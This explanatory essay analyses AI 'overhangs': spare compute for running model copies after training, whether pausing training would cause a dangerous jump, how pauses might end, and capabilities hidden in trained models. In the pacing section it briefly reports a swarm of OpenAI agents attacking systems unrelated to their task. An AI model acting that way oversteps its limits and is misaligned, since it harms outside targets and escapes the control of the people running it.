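Training a neural network takes much more computation than running it, so a developer with a cluster big enough for training has enough computing capacity to run extra copies afterwards. Shulman and Sandberg had assumed that an AI limited by hardware would arrive with little room for extra copies, because researchers would already be using all the hardware they could afford.

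The size of this surplus follows from two rules of thumb. Let N be the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a language model, and let D be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on.

To produce one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. In training, it has to process the token in the same way and then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. Working backwards takes about 4N operations, so training takes about 6N per token and 6ND in all. Dividing the cost of training by the cost of producing one token gives:

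6ND / 2N = 3D

So the computation that goes into training could instead produce about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. The number of parameters cancels out, which means that the result is the same for a small model and a giant one. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. For them, N is the part in use, and it still cancels.)

Now suppose the model trains on 15 trillion tokens for 90 days. The same cluster, working for another 90 days, could produce 45 trillion tokens. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so that is about 5.8 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, or around seven words, there is room for about 580,000 copies. In general:

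copies = 3D / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

Leading developers seldom publish these inputs for their newest models, so an exact figure for 2026 would be guesswork. It is easy to see how the answer changes, though:

| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 580,000 |
| Training on 45 trillion tokens in the same 90 days | 1,740,000 |
| Training for 180 days on a cluster half the size | 290,000 |
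| Each copy writes 100 tokens a second | 58,000 |

The surplus tends to grow as training runs do. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute in the same 90 days, and splits the increase evenly between model size and training data, each grows tenfold. The new cluster can then run ten times as many copies of the new model as the old cluster could run of the old one.

For this model on this cluster, 580,000 is an upper bound, because it is based on the chips' efficiency in training, which is usually higher than their efficiency in producing text. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can fetch parameters from memory once and use them on thousands of tokens, whereas a copy that is writing has to finish each token before starting the next. Operators can reduce this inefficiency by serving many copies together, but each copy needs memory for the text it is working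 on, and the memory may run out while much of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused. The figure of 2N also leaves out the computation for attention to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

The copies have to read as well as write. If each one reads nine tokens for every token it writes, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, the number of copies falls from 580,000 to 58,000. If the chips are also only a fifth as efficient as they were in training, it falls to about 12,000. The nine-to-one ratio and the one-fifth efficiency are invented, but neither is extreme for an AI that works through documents all day. The developer will also want some of the chips for its existing customers and for training the next model.

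A developer can raise the number again by compressing the model or using less precise arithmetic, though either changes the model slightly. It can also rent chips beyond its own cluster. Many recent models are trained further by attempting problems and having their answers graded. Calculating 6ND for the original text leaves out this extra computation, so the cluster behind such a model may be bigger than the formula suggests.

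It is harder to define one useful copy. "Reasoning" models can write thousands of tokens before answering. If the first AI that can do a certain job needs 1,000 times as many tokens as the example allows, the hardware could run at most 580 copies. Developers can often get better results by using more computation for each answer, so the first system to reach a given level of ability may well be very expensive to run. Its early arrival would then look more like the one Shulman and Sandberg described, with few copies at first and more as costs fall.

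Even 580,000 copies may not be much of a shock if the developer was already running 500,000 copies of a slightly weaker model on the same chips. All of them would then get a bit better within days, which no human workforce could do. The shock would be much greater if the old model could not do the job at all.

It is also unclear how much so many extra workers would speed up research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study from the research group Forethought, software progress accelerates only if a quantity called r is greater than 1. This quantity depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and on how much researchers get in each other's way as more of them work in parallel. Sandberg's guess about 10,000 researchers was a strong version of the same point. Copies of one model may get in each other's way more than people do, since they will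 tend to have the same ideas.

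## Room to enlarge training, and the argument against pausing AI

The worries described so far are about what happens once a piece of software is finished and can run on many machines. In 2020 people began to worry about training as well. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 that May. It had much the same design as GPT-2, from the year before, but over 100 times as many parameters, and it could translate, write passable news stories and do simple arithmetic without any training aimed at those tasks. If size alone could do that, a company with enough money might get a far more capable model without any new idea, just by paying for a larger training run.

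Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that the world could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3. The computing for GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million, and the labour perhaps another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could therefore afford to spend $1 billion or more on a run 100 times as large, and Jones expected such projects within months. He thought even a 1,000-fold increase was plausible in the very near term.

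He also went through other things that might get in the way:

| Possible constraint | Jones's estimate | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Text to train on | A 1,000-fold run would want 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books hold more words than that | Probably not an obstacle |
| Connecting the chips | 500,000 chips to link together, not 500 | Possibly serious |
| Supply of chips | GPT-3 needed about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales | A problem if several companies scaled up at once |
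| Cost of running the model | About $2 per page of output | Still very cheap |

By these figures, a single hundredfold run would have used up a whole quarter of NVIDIA's data-centre sales.

Nine months later, nobody had announced a training run close to 100 times the size of GPT-3's, and Jones wrote that the people who controlled the budgets were much harder to convince than he had expected. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at roughly 70 times GPT-3's training compute, so the increase Jones had expected within months took nearly three years and still fell a little short. One participant in the original discussion had suggested a reason, that Google and its sister company DeepMind did not believe scaling would work. The money and much of the hardware were available, but Jones had been wrong about what was limiting larger training runs.

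Companies have since become much more willing to spend on compute. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic now spends on compute at roughly the rate Google spent on all its research and capital investment in 2020, by Jones's figures.

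After all this spending, there may still be room for larger runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so 10²⁶ is only about 300 times as many.

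Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, and Anthropic's compute spending for one quarter would pay for about 70 such runs. Anthropic could not start a run 70 times as large next month. Many of its chips are serving customers or running experiments, they are not all in one place, and its biggest models may already use much more than 10²⁶ operations. But a developer that badly wanted a much larger run could probably get one by giving up other uses of its compute, so some training-compute overhang remains.

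### The argument against a pause

In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A common objection was that stopping would make matters worse later:

1. A pause stops developers from starting larger training runs.
2. Chips and training methods keep improving in the meantime.
3. The pause ends abruptly.
4. Developers catch up at once with where they would have been.
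5. The jump is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

RobertM (2024), in *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, points out that people draw two different conclusions from this argument. Some conclude that a pause gains less time than it seems to, which is probably true if the first four premises are even partly true. Others conclude that a pause does more harm than good, a much stronger claim that also requires the fifth premise.

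OpenAI had used similar reasoning a month before the letter, though not about a pause. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023, said that many at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then take off slowly. One reason to expect a slow takeoff from an early AGI was that it would have "less of a compute overhang". The longer AGI takes, the cheaper and more plentiful chips will be when it arrives, as Shulman and Sandberg had argued in 2010. The same essay said that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of their training compute. Such a limit would create a training-compute overhang unless growth in the supply of chips slowed too.

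A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise that much, and so far he has not. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, put OpenAI's total at about a tenth of the $7 trillion.

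Altman's defenders could say that new chips do not add to an idle stock if companies use each batch immediately and learn from the results. This might well make progress towards AGI more gradual. But Altman's 2023 argument relied on chips being scarce when AGI arrives, and building more chips does not make them scarcer. So Lovely's criticism seems right, at least about that argument.

### Three years under a cap

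To estimate how large a jump would follow a pause, suppose governments forbid any training run larger than today's largest for three years and then lift the ban. Suppose also that training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth, but its estimate relies partly on guesses about unpublished figures, and Kaplan says the guesses about Claude were too high.

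If everything behind the fourfold annual growth continues, developers will be able to afford runs 4³ = 64 times as large by the end of the three-year pause. But better chips account for only part of that growth. If the computation a dollar buys increases 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years, the remaining factor of 2.9 has to come mostly from bigger budgets. If budgets stay flat and only the chips improve, developers will be able to afford runs 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as large after three years.

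Training methods improve too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year, faster than most earlier estimates. Over three years, that is a factor of 216. Multiplying it by 64 gives nearly 14,000, which makes a pause seem very dangerous.

However, a cap on compute does not stop developers from using better methods under the cap. They could train a new model every few months with the same amount of compute, and each would be better than the last. After three years, the best would match a model that would have needed 216 times as much compute at the start. That progress would have come gradually, so the only sudden gain from lifting the cap would be from the extra compute.

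A ban on training any new models would be different, since better methods could then accumulate unused. The last column compares the stored gain with ordinary progress, in which compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold:

| Rule for three years | What grows in the meantime | Stored gain | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute per run | Methods, chips | 2.7-fold | 4 months |
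| Cap on compute per run | Methods, chips, budgets | 64-fold | 16 months |
| No new models at all | Methods, chips | 590-fold | 24 months |
| No new models at all | Methods, chips, budgets | 13,800-fold | 36 months |

The last two rows are probably too high, because researchers who cannot train new models would have trouble finding out which methods work.

A commenter on RobertM's post got an even larger number, about 32,000, for a three-year pause. He assumed that each year chips would become four times as good, algorithms would improve at least as fast and budgets would double. He got the fourfold figure by comparing two generations of NVIDIA's gaming cards and assumed three new generations in three years, but NVIDIA has released them about two years apart. He also counted all the algorithmic progress as stored up during the pause, although he expected the pause only to cap the largest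 runs.

The table multiplies compute and methods as if they were independent, but some improvements are worth more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the run. Suppose a new method halves the cost of a run at the size of the cap but cuts the cost of a run 64 times as large by four-fifths. Developers gain a factor of 2 from it under the cap and a factor of 5 at the larger size once the cap is lifted, so a further factor of 2.5 has been stored after all.

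The need for more data would make it harder to enlarge training suddenly after a pause. If developers split a 64-fold increase in compute evenly between model size and training text, they need eight times as much text. A company that trained on 15 trillion tokens before the pause would need 120 trillion after it. It could use the compute in other ways, such as having the model practise on problems with checkable answers, but it would have to prepare the problems first.

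### Would developers be ready to catch up?

RobertM mainly objects that a pause would also slow the growth of the resources that are supposed to accumulate during it. If AI companies cannot start larger training runs, they have less reason to order chips, and chip makers have less reason to invest in new designs and factories. Fewer people would enter the field or work on the tools that large runs need. If all of these fall behind, no single change at the end of the pause can make up for the delay.

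Commenters replied that chip makers have other customers and that people would keep using the existing models. RobertM answered that AI chips had been scarce even during the boom, so manufacturers were evidently cautious about expanding and would be more cautious in a slump. This was a fair point when he drafted the post in 2023, but it has weakened since. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill is now more than 20 times what it spent in the whole of 2023, and a cap on training would not stop it from serving its customers. Developers have also signed very large contracts for future computing capacity, though they could presumably renegotiate some of them. The stored increase might therefore be well above 2.7-fold under a cap on individual runs. RobertM's argument would be stronger if a wider halt also restricted the use of AI.

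A developer that had the chips after a pause would not necessarily know how to use them. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, the developer jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

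A model as large as GPT-4 would surely have been worse if somebody had trained it in 2018, partly because nobody had practice with runs of that size. Similarly, a run of 10²⁸ operations should go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Jones raised the same difficulty when he wondered about connecting 500,000 chips. During a cap, developers could practice some of this work, since they could still build large clusters and use them to serve customers, but they could not practice a single enormous run.

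AI progress also speeds up further progress, because better models bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and new data, and help with research. Stein-Perlman argues that a pause interrupts this feedback, which makes a full catch-up less likely. Models help with research much more now than when he wrote. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, as Fortune (2026) reported, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

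The effect on overall progress is much smaller than those numbers suggest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers at a leading company about 1.6 times as fast but speeds up AI progress as a whole by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, since engineering is only part of the work. Developers would keep their existing agents throughout the pause and could make better ones under the cap. Even if they lost a 1.2-times speedup entirely, they would do as much research in three years as they would have done in two and a half with it. So this loop gives little reason to expect a slow restart.

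### How a pause would end

Stein-Perlman notes that what developers would do without a limit on training doesn't matter if the limit is stable and nobody can evade it. The danger comes from limits that disappear suddenly. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or developers might move abroad. A government might also rush to repeal its limit because it thinks a rival country is getting ahead.

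That last possibility is plausible. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's response was also hostile. If either government had accepted a pause reluctantly, the pause would be at risk whenever the other country announced an impressive model.

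Lawmakers could write a gradual ending into the rule from the start. Suppose the stored increase is 64-fold, which is six doublings, and the ceiling doubles every three months once the three years are over. If developers' capacity stands still, the ceiling stops limiting them after 18 months. If their capacity keeps doubling every six months, the ceiling takes three years to catch up. Training compute would still grow quickly in that period, 16-fold a year instead of the usual fourfold, but testers would at least have some models of intermediate size to examine. Stein-Perlman prefers a slowly rising ceiling, or safety audits of large training runs, to a ceiling that simply ends. Neither measure would help if a court struck down the whole law.

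### Early months and late months

A pause also delays the danger, so even a sharp jump afterward does not show that the pause was a mistake. The case against pausing usually rests on the idea that safety researchers learn most from models that are nearly dangerous, so extra time would be more useful once such models exist than it is now.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 10 points on some scale of ability, the best model today is at 0, and progress is 5 points a year. Without a pause, AI becomes dangerous in 24 months, and researchers have models above 8 points for the last 4.8 of those months. With a three-year pause, followed by progress at three times the old speed, AI becomes dangerous in 44 months, but researchers have models above 8 points for only the last 1.6 months.

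They have gained about 23 months with weaker models and lost about 3 with the strongest. The pause does net harm only if a month with the strongest models is worth more than about seven months with weaker ones. If developers caught up instantly, that threshold would fall to three and a half months. This comparison leaves out other drawbacks of a pause, such as delayed medical benefits and the chance that a less careful developer takes the lead.

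RobertM makes a similar argument without the numbers. Researchers lose valuable time only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would have passed through the same levels without a pause. People who worry about overhangs often expect that last stretch to take only a year or two even without a pause. Developers would have to catch up within months for researchers to lose much of that time, and he doubts they could.

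The number of early months worth trading for one later month probably depends on when the trade is made. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world, and studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Amodei was building a company in 2023, so his opposition to a pause then is not surprising. But if he is even roughly right, extra time with current models is worth far more than extra time was in 2023, and the overhang objection to slowing down is correspondingly weaker.

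### Pacing instead of pausing

In his essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed "pacing", in which outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments then try to reach a global agreement. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier.

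Amodei still rejects a complete halt. He has chosen short delays, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (InfoCity, 2026). Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next flagship model by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between generations of models.

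Delays this short build up little overhang. At fourfold a year, growth over 90 days is a factor of about 1.4, and over six weeks it is less than 1.2. Over the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, it would have been a factor of 2. The overhang objection is much stronger against pauses that last for years, which some people think are necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

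A halt to research would prevent better methods from accumulating, which a halt to training alone would not. Compliance would also be much harder to verify, because an experiment on a few hundred chips looks a lot like any other computing job.

Developers are also arguing about what to limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. A limit on loss would account for some better methods as well as compute. But a developer can later make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

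Kaplan made the same objection in his reply. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese summary of it, lists loss alongside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss is better, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and a delay before a company uses that model to build the next one.

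A limit on training compute alone has the same weakness. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and some Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier when they came out, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. If methods matter more than compute, a cap would slow AI less than its supporters hope, but it would also create less of an overhang, so lifting it would cause a smaller jump than its critics fear.

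It also means that a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. If methods improve sixfold a year, whatever takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10²⁵, according to remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. At a sixfold annual improvement, the threshold would have to be lowered again before the end of 2027.

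International agreements may face a harder problem. Some proposals would let researchers publish better methods, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN (2026) asks in *backslashN's Shortform* whether that assumption still holds if frontier models need so little compute. One reply was that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the best ones to have used more. But if a 10²⁶ run costs something like $140 million, a great many companies could pay for one, and inspectors would have to watch far more clusters than they might have planned for.

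Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to find better methods. Limiting all the compute a developer uses for research, not just the size of its largest training run, would therefore slow that work too. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from running models for customers on the same chips.

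## Abilities hidden in trained models

Some trained models have abilities that nobody has noticed. Since late 2022, people have often called these unnoticed abilities a "capability overhang". Someone who thinks of the right prompt can bring them out without any new chips. A law that capped training would not remove them, because it would leave existing models as they are.

A company can build a language model without knowing what it can do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, so they can forecast it well, but they can't forecast individual skills nearly as well. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the version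 with 13 billion did so 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion 80% of the time. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average error barely moves, just as one day's weather is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

OpenAI learned that GPT-3 could add numbers because it tested for this. But no developer can test everything people might type into a language model. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3 tuned for role-playing. Players worked out how to make it discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

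Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Ganguli's co-authors, popularised the term "capabilities overhang" for the problem. He used it in *Import AI 310*, the 28 November issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2022), when discussing a list of 137 abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, including word unscrambling and knowledge of Swahili proverbs. People knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each one. Clark asked what else the models could do that nobody had thought to test.

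The list alone doesn't quite support that conclusion. An overhang requires a skill that people have missed in an existing model. A skill that appears suddenly at a larger size surprises whoever trains the larger model, but they may find it on the first day.

People have discovered some abilities of trained models only by using them. Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, said that the company had not expected it to speak Italian or write Python, and learned from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes his conclusion that a developer has to give a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities. *Hackathons and Model Capabilities*, a first-hand account of early work with GPT-3, describes how a participant discovered that one version could use Mermaid, a text notation for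 drawing diagrams. OpenAI's o3 had been public for about two weeks in April 2025 before the journalist Kelsey Piper noticed how well it could tell where a photograph had been taken.

When GPT-4 came out, Clark (2023) also applied the phrase "capability overhang" to it in *Import AI 321*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do, and that the cleverest uses would emerge over months and years. This also meant that nobody knew all the ways people could misuse it.

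### What changed with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after Clark's November newsletter. More than a million people signed up within five days, according to the Star Tribune's *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*. In December, James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge, quoted Clark and used "capability overhang" to explain what was happening. A friend of Vincent's who had never formally learned to code had already used ChatGPT to write an Excel macro that saved him hours of work. Vincent thought the bottleneck had always been access.

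He defined the overhang as skills that researchers had not begun to investigate. But programmers had known for more than a year that OpenAI's models could write code, so his friend's macro was an example of an unused capability rather than a hidden one. Many writers have since used the phrase for both, as he did.

ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in several ways at once:

| | GPT-3 in 2020 | ChatGPT in 2022 | Did the change release an existing ability? |
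|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5, an upgrade | Mostly no, since a better model has new abilities |
| Further training | Little beyond predicting text | Training to follow instructions and hold a conversation | Probably, in large part |
| Interface | A service for developers | A chat box on a website | Yes |
| Price | Paid | Free | Yes |

In its launch announcement, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, an earlier version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (quoted in The Verge's *ChatGPT started a new kind of AI race*, 2023). OpenAI was already selling access to such models, so the November upgrade was fairly small for its paying customers.

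Nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes, such as offering the 2020 model free in the same chat box. Five days after ChatGPT launched, Gruber (2022) wrote on his technology blog that he suspected the critical factor was that it was free and easy to use. He pointed out that interest in AI art had similarly surged once Midjourney made it easy and free.

The further training probably mattered a great deal too. In *Import AI 320*, Clark asked two models for a short story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges. A 20-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions wrote a coherent passage about angry clocks of brass and copper. An untuned 175-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3's design wrote "I am a clock" and then variations on it. Clark thought he could have got a much better story out of the larger model with some fiddling. This was only one prompt, but a million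 people would probably not have kept using a model that needed such fiddling.

### Getting more from the same model

Researchers have measured some of these gains. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then fed this text back to it with a request for the final answer. They did not change the model. They also tried two ways of wording the final request, which is why most of the scores below are ranges:

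| Test | Score without the sentence | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 18–23% | 79% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10–13% | 41% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up after four people flip it or leave it | 13–54% | 88–91% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69–73% | 64–65% |

The arithmetic gains are large and hardly depend on the wording. On the coin test, where questions have only two possible answers, a score of 13% probably means that the model was answering in the wrong form. Asking for the answer differently removed more than half of the apparent gain. The sentence did not help with common sense.

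Such gains can add up. The same sentence raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 12.5% to 43%. The score reached 70% when the researchers also had the model attempt each problem many times and took its most common answer.

The note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* observes that researchers published the technique 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and concludes that a public model had been much more capable than people thought. That conclusion is partly right, but Kojima and colleagues mostly tested a later model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so their scores don't show what the 2020 model could do. Some AI Dungeon players also seem to have found the technique before academics did. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that only sufficiently large models can use it, so part of the delay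 may have been a wait for models that were good enough.

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the help of a new technique, and without the technique it would have needed compute C′ to do as well. Then:

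compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) measures the gain from an improvement made after training as the increase in training compute that would have raised performance by the same amount. The data came from published papers, so the paper could often establish only a minimum. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than 20-fold.

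| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| InstructGPT's training | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

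If training compute grows fivefold a year, a ninefold increase takes about 16 months, so on those tests, changing the prompt without any further training matched more than a year of growth in training compute. The figure for InstructGPT is so large because predicting more web text is a very slow way to learn to follow instructions, not because the model was thousands of times better in general. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of the typical gain.

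For later models, Kaplan's comparison of loss and ability gives a rough estimate of how much the changes after pretraining contributed. On a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5, with a much lower loss, scored only 10 points higher. So the changes after pretraining raised the score about twice as much as a substantial improvement in pretraining did. These changes included more computation for each answer and long reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The scores don't show whether the practice drew out abilities the models already had or gave them new ones.

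### When was the ability already there?

Every program that could run on a computer is in some sense already in the computer, and nobody would call that an overhang. To say that an ability was already in a model, we need some limit on what people may do to get it out. Two tests help:

1. How much does the method cost, compared with training the model in the first place?
2. How much new information does the method give the model?

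Step-by-step prompting passes both tests easily. It requires no training, though each answer takes more computation. The added sentence has 24 characters, or fewer than 200 bits in ordinary text encoding, and it is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers or a method for finding them. The model must already have learned any arithmetic it does afterwards. A long prompt might not pass. If a user pastes in a chapter on probability and the model then solves probability problems, some of the ability may have come from the chapter.

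Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, is usually cheap. Clark describes Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for about $600 from one of Meta's smaller language models. In a blind comparison of answers, Alpaca beat the much larger OpenAI model that had supplied its training examples by 90 wins to 89. Alpaca passes the cost test, but the second test is harder to apply because those examples could have taught Alpaca some of the larger model's skills as well as how to reply. Clark suspected that Alpaca did so well partly because it imitated a far more expensive model.

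The bookkeeping company Larkfield could face the same uncertainty. Suppose it spends $600 fine-tuning its model on 500 reports in its house format, and another $600 fine-tuning it on the tax code of a country that the original training data left out. Afterwards the model can write Larkfield's reports and answer questions about that country's taxes. Larkfield spent the same amount on each ability, but the model already had most of what it needed only for the reports.

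The two tests can give conflicting results for a long reinforcement-learning run. If a program marks each attempt right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit of information, so a million attempts supply at most a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes. When the model succeeds only 2% of the time, the average falls to about 0.14 bits per attempt, because nearly every mark is a predictable "wrong". This is very little information compared with the text a model reads in pretraining, so by the second test the run seems to be drawing out an ability the model already had. But the million attempts can also use a great deal of compute, which by the first test is evidence against that conclusion.

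I would not rely on the second test alone here.

A system that searches for long enough can produce knowledge that nobody gave it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, started with random moves and learned from the results of games against itself. Each result carried less than two bits of information, but the program developed a skill at chess that it did not have at the start.

### Does reinforcement learning reveal reasoning or create it?

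Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using problems in maths and programming that a computer can mark. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why such training might only strengthen what a model can already do. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model according to:

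advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt out of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the successful approach. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (A tiny constant in the real formula prevents division by zero.) A model with a 2% chance of success will get at least one of eight attempts right about 15% of the time. With a chance of one in 100,000, it would need about 12,500 groups of eight to produce one success. It might still learn to solve such a problem if practice on easier ones raised its chance of success.

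To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 23% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

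A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@100 of 87%, meaning an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. That score can badly overstate the model's skill. If a program can check the answers, as with many coding tasks, somebody could run the model until it succeeds, which takes 50 attempts on average. But a patient who received 100 answers to a medical question would have no way to pick out the two good ones. Random guessing can also inflate the score. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random gives a pass@256 of 23%.

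Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They covered maths, programming and problems with images, and the maths models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

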